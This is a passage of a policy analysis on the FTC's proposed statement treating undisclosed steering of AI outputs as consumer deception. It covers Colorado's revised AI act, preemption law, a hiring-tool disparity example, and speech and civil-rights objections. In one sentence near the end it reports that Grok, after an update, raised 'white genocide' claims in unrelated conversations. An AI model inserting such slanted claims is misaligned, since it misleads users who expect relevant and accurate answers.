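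3. A company that deliberately steers its system toward a different goal, without telling users, is therefore probably deceiving them. It makes no difference whether the company acts on its own politics, under public pressure or to comply with a state law.
4. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts it.

The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".

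The FTC's theory doesn't cover honest errors. If a model invents a court case because of the limits of the technology, the company hasn't deceived anyone, though it may have if it misrepresented how often this happens. The FTC also exempted cybersecurity measures and restrictions on speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026).

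A company may also steer its system openly. The FTC said that a clear and conspicuous disclosure can change what consumers expect, but that a line buried in the terms of service can't. The further a system departs from what people would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be. The FTC gave little guidance on wording. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) asks, for example, whether it would be enough to say that a company's outputs comply with antidiscrimination law.

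The third step follows fairly easily if the first two are sound, but both are open to dispute. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by TechFreedom, considers the marketing lines puffery, meaning vague praise that the law doesn't treat as a factual promise. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that the major developers warn users that outputs may be wrong. This reply is weaker because a warning about mistakes doesn't disclose that the company has chosen to give users a less accurate answer.

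The FTC also cited no survey of what consumers believe. The 90% figure suggests that people rarely check answers, but it doesn't show which goals they think a model pursues. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who once advised Lina Khan, notes that in its *International Harvester* decision the FTC refused to treat the mere sale of a product as an implied promise that it was reasonably safe. The agency worried that doing so would leave deception with almost no limits. Its theory about what AI products imply is close to the one it rejected there.

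The FTC took comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and there was no public sign of a final version by early December. Even if finalized, the statement would only be guidance.

### What Colorado's revised act requires

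The FTC (2026) said in its announcement that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". But Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the rules that had prompted the executive order were already gone. The FTC acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" the law, but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

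The new version, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. It excludes AI systems that aren't intended for such decisions, so most conversations with a general chatbot fall outside it. Its main provisions are:

- Developers must give specified documentation to the businesses that use their tools.
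- Those businesses must notify the people affected.
- If someone sues over discrimination under existing state law, the act divides the fault between the developer and the business. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, documented, advertised, configured or otherwise agreed to.
- Only the attorney general can enforce the act itself, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

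None of these provisions requires anyone to give a false answer or keep a secret. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC objects to the third. It reasons that a developer who might have to pay for a customer's discrimination will adjust the tool's outputs to avoid liability.

Colorado's law does create that incentive, but so does federal employment law. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, so an employer with a biased hiring tool already risks liability in every state. If pressure to reduce disparities were enough to conflict with Section 5, a federal civil rights law would conflict with it too.

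Pressure to adjust a tool is also different from pressure to hide the adjustment. Colorado's act makes hiding it a little harder, because it requires developers to document their tools and businesses to notify people.

### A hiring tool with a smaller disparity

Suppose a company sells software that recommends job applicants for interviews. The first version marks people down heavily for gaps in their employment, which affects group B more than group A. The vendor reduces that penalty for everyone and tests both versions on 1,000 applicants from each group:

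| | Original tool | Adjusted tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended in group A | 300 | 264 |
| Recommended in group B | 180 | 216 |
| Total recommended | 480 | 480 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Recommended applicants who would do the job well | 384 (80%) | 379 (79%) |

The adjusted tool passes the four-fifths screen but loses five good recommendations in 480. If the groups were defined by race or sex, federal employment law would have barred the vendor from reaching this result by adding points to every score in group B.

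Whether the vendor has deceived the employers who buy the tool depends on what it tells them.

Suppose first that the vendor advertises the tool as ranking people "only by predicted performance". That is false, because the vendor also chose the penalty to narrow a disparity. If employers would care about the difference, the FTC could bring a deception case without a new legal theory. But the vendor could fix the false claim by changing the advertisement, and would not have to change the tool or violate Colorado law.

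If the vendor promises only to "help you find great people" and doesn't mention the adjustment, the FTC would have to argue that employers understood the slogan as a promise of the most accurate prediction possible. The vendor would reply that the slogan is puffery, and that employers bound by discrimination law expect a hiring tool to take that law into account. The vendor seems to have the better argument, although no court has decided a case like this.

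Finally, suppose the vendor states on its product page and above each list of recommendations that it reduced the penalty for employment gaps to narrow differences between groups, and that accuracy fell from 80% to 79% in its tests. Then the vendor misleads nobody and can still meet its duties in Colorado. The law firm Steptoe also sees prominent disclosure as a way to comply with both laws.

The vendor might lose some sales by making the disclosure, because an employer could prefer a rival's tool or worry that a rejected applicant from group A would use the statement in a lawsuit. That gives the vendor a reason to stay silent, but Colorado didn't require it to.

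The example assumes that reducing the disparity makes the tool less accurate, which isn't always true. If employment gaps were a poor guide to performance in group B, the adjusted tool might have found more good workers than the original. ZwillGen gives the example of facial recognition, which worked badly on women and people with darker skin until developers trained it on more varied faces. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* makes a similar objection to the FTC's premise. When correcting a bias improves accuracy, the company hasn't produced a worse output, so the FTC has no case under its theory.

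### Why the preemption argument is weak

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute or by regulating a field so completely that it leaves the states no room. Congress did neither in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Every state has its own consumer protection law, and the FTC often works with states to enforce these laws, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains.

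That leaves conflict preemption, which applies when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals. The hiring vendor can obey both by telling the truth about its tool. ICLE favors uniform federal policy on AI, but it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act.

The FTC therefore has to rely on the obstacle argument. The one case it cited, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), concerned a Michigan law that required interstate gas pipelines to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the Michigan law because Congress had given a federal regulator comprehensive control over the interstate gas business. Congress has given the FTC no comparable control over the design of AI systems. Moriarty adds that later decisions have narrowed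 this kind of preemption, and that Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

Arnold & Porter suggests a better argument for the FTC, that laws like Colorado's push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. The argument might work against a state law that required constant, complicated adjustments. It is less convincing against SB 26-189, because a developer that has to document its tool already has much of the material for a disclosure.

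Using a policy statement also makes preemption harder, because preemption comes from a statute or a valid regulation, and a policy statement is neither. The FTC did override some state laws in the 1980s, but it used a binding rule about specific practices. Its Credit Practices Rule banned certain harsh debt collection tactics that those laws allowed. A federal appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had limited its effect on state law to direct conflicts, as IAPP's *A view from DC* recounts.

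In 2005 the FCC published a policy statement setting out principles for an open internet. Three years later it ordered the cable company Comcast to change how it managed its network because Comcast had contravened those principles. An appeals court threw out the order in 2010. "Policy statements are just that—statements of policy," the judges wrote, adding that they don't delegate regulatory authority. For the same reason, the FCC would need to find authority over AI models in its communications statutes before any disclosure standard it adopts under Trump's order could displace a state law.

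The FTC could write a binding rule instead. A narrow rule requiring companies to disclose when they put another goal ahead of accuracy would have a reasonable chance of surviving in court. But it would preempt very little state law, because it would conflict only with laws that forbade the disclosure. A rule that set a national accuracy standard for AI would displace more state law, but it would face a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

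The FTC wrote cautiously that federal law preempts a state law "to the extent it conflicts", and it did not find that Colorado's act conflicts. When it published the proposal, no federal court had ruled on the preemption theory.

### The case for one national standard

The administration's underlying complaint is stronger than the FTC's legal theory. *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills nationwide, most of them in the states. A developer can't easily build fifty versions of a model, so it will tend to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Californian legislators can then end up making policy for people who never voted for them. Large companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply, but a startup may delay or abandon a product.

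This argument is strongest against state laws on how developers build and train models. It is weaker against a law like Colorado's, which regulates particular decisions about people. A vendor can give the same documentation to customers in every state, and an employer can add a notice to its forms in Colorado. States can also reduce the differences between their rules, as insurance regulators did when 24 of them adopted the same model bulletin.

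R Street thinks Congress should set the national standard. The executive order also calls for legislation, separately from the FTC's statement. An act of Congress could expressly preempt state laws and replace them with federal protections. The FTC's statement offers no replacement, so if a court used it to strike down Colorado's liability provision, a rejected applicant would lose some protection.

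### Objections on speech and politics

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed some of the most detailed objections. The three advocacy groups argue that there is no neutral version of a language model for a developer to distort, because developers choose what a model reads, which answers to reward in training and what standing instructions to give it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The groups say developers' choices about their models deserve the same protection.

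They compare the proposal to a federal agency telling newspapers that, because they claim to report the truth, they must change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. The government can often require companies to disclose plain facts, but these groups argue it can't make a company announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy. They would be more willing to accept a duty to publish a model's standing instructions, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't require the company to characterize its own beliefs.

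R Street and ICLE are usually more sympathetic to the administration's aims, but they raise similar objections. R Street warned the FTC against "algorithmic speech-policing", and ICLE compared chatbot answers to search results, which some courts have treated as protected speech. Both groups want fewer state AI laws, so it is hard to dismiss their objections as a defense of those laws.

The FTC has not publicly answered the comments. Arnold & Porter expects it to say that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The proposal partly supports this answer. Moriarty reads the FTC's legal analysis as concerning what companies say about their models, rather than what the models output. A developer may build a left-wing chatbot if it doesn't misrepresent the chatbot's politics.

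That is a good answer for explicit claims, and the three groups agree that the FTC may punish a company that lies about its product. It is a much weaker answer for implied claims. If every chatbot implicitly promises neutrality, a developer that never advertised it must still publish a disclaimer or change its answers, and officials must decide which answers are slanted. The FTC conceded that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". The speech objection is probably weaker for a hiring tool that produces a score than for a chatbot that answers questions about history.

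Critics also doubt that the FTC would apply the theory evenly. The FTC's examples include "so-called 'equity'" and the correction of historical injustices, and none involves a model slanted to the right. The three groups contrast the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which Trump has called "woke", with its treatment of xAI. They note that the FTC took no action when Grok, after an update, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

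This is a reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence of how the FTC would use the theory, because the agency hasn't yet brought a case under it. The groups also warn that a later FTC could use the same theory against a model's answers about vaccines or climate change, and that warning doesn't depend on the present commissioners' motives.

Others object to the effect on civil rights. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that complying with a state AI law isn't deceptive and that the FTC is bypassing the legislative process.

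### Using an agency to remove duties

The vague wording that lets an agency apply an old statute to a new harm also lets it argue that the statute displaces a state's protections, though people who wanted agencies to act in place of Congress mostly expected them to add protections. In 2023 Khan's FTC used Section 5 to require Rite Aid to test facial recognition for errors that affected some groups more than others. In 2026 Ferguson's FTC used the same section, which Congress hadn't changed since, to suggest that a company might deceive people by reducing such disparities without telling them.

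An agency can discourage a practice without winning the legal argument. A small vendor that reads the FTC's proposal may decide that adjusting its hiring tool is risky and disclosing the adjustment is awkward, so it might stop looking for disparities. The vendor would still be liable for discrimination, but applicants would be worse off, and there would be no decision to challenge in court.

Removing the state duty is harder. The CFPB could delete the effects test because it was in the agency's own regulation, but the FTC didn't write Colorado's act and can't repeal it. A company that ignores the act because of the proposal is relying on an untested theory in an unfinished document. The April court order may delay enforcement if it still applies to the new version, but that protection comes from xAI's lawsuit, not the FTC.

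The proposal could also increase federal regulation. Moriarty points out that if selling an AI product implies a promise of accuracy, it may imply other promises too. Users might reasonably expect a chatbot to keep their personal information secure, or to recommend products without favoring advertisers. A future FTC could treat a breach of either expectation as deception and cite Ferguson's reasoning, even though Trump asked for the statement as part of a plan to reduce the burden on AI companies.
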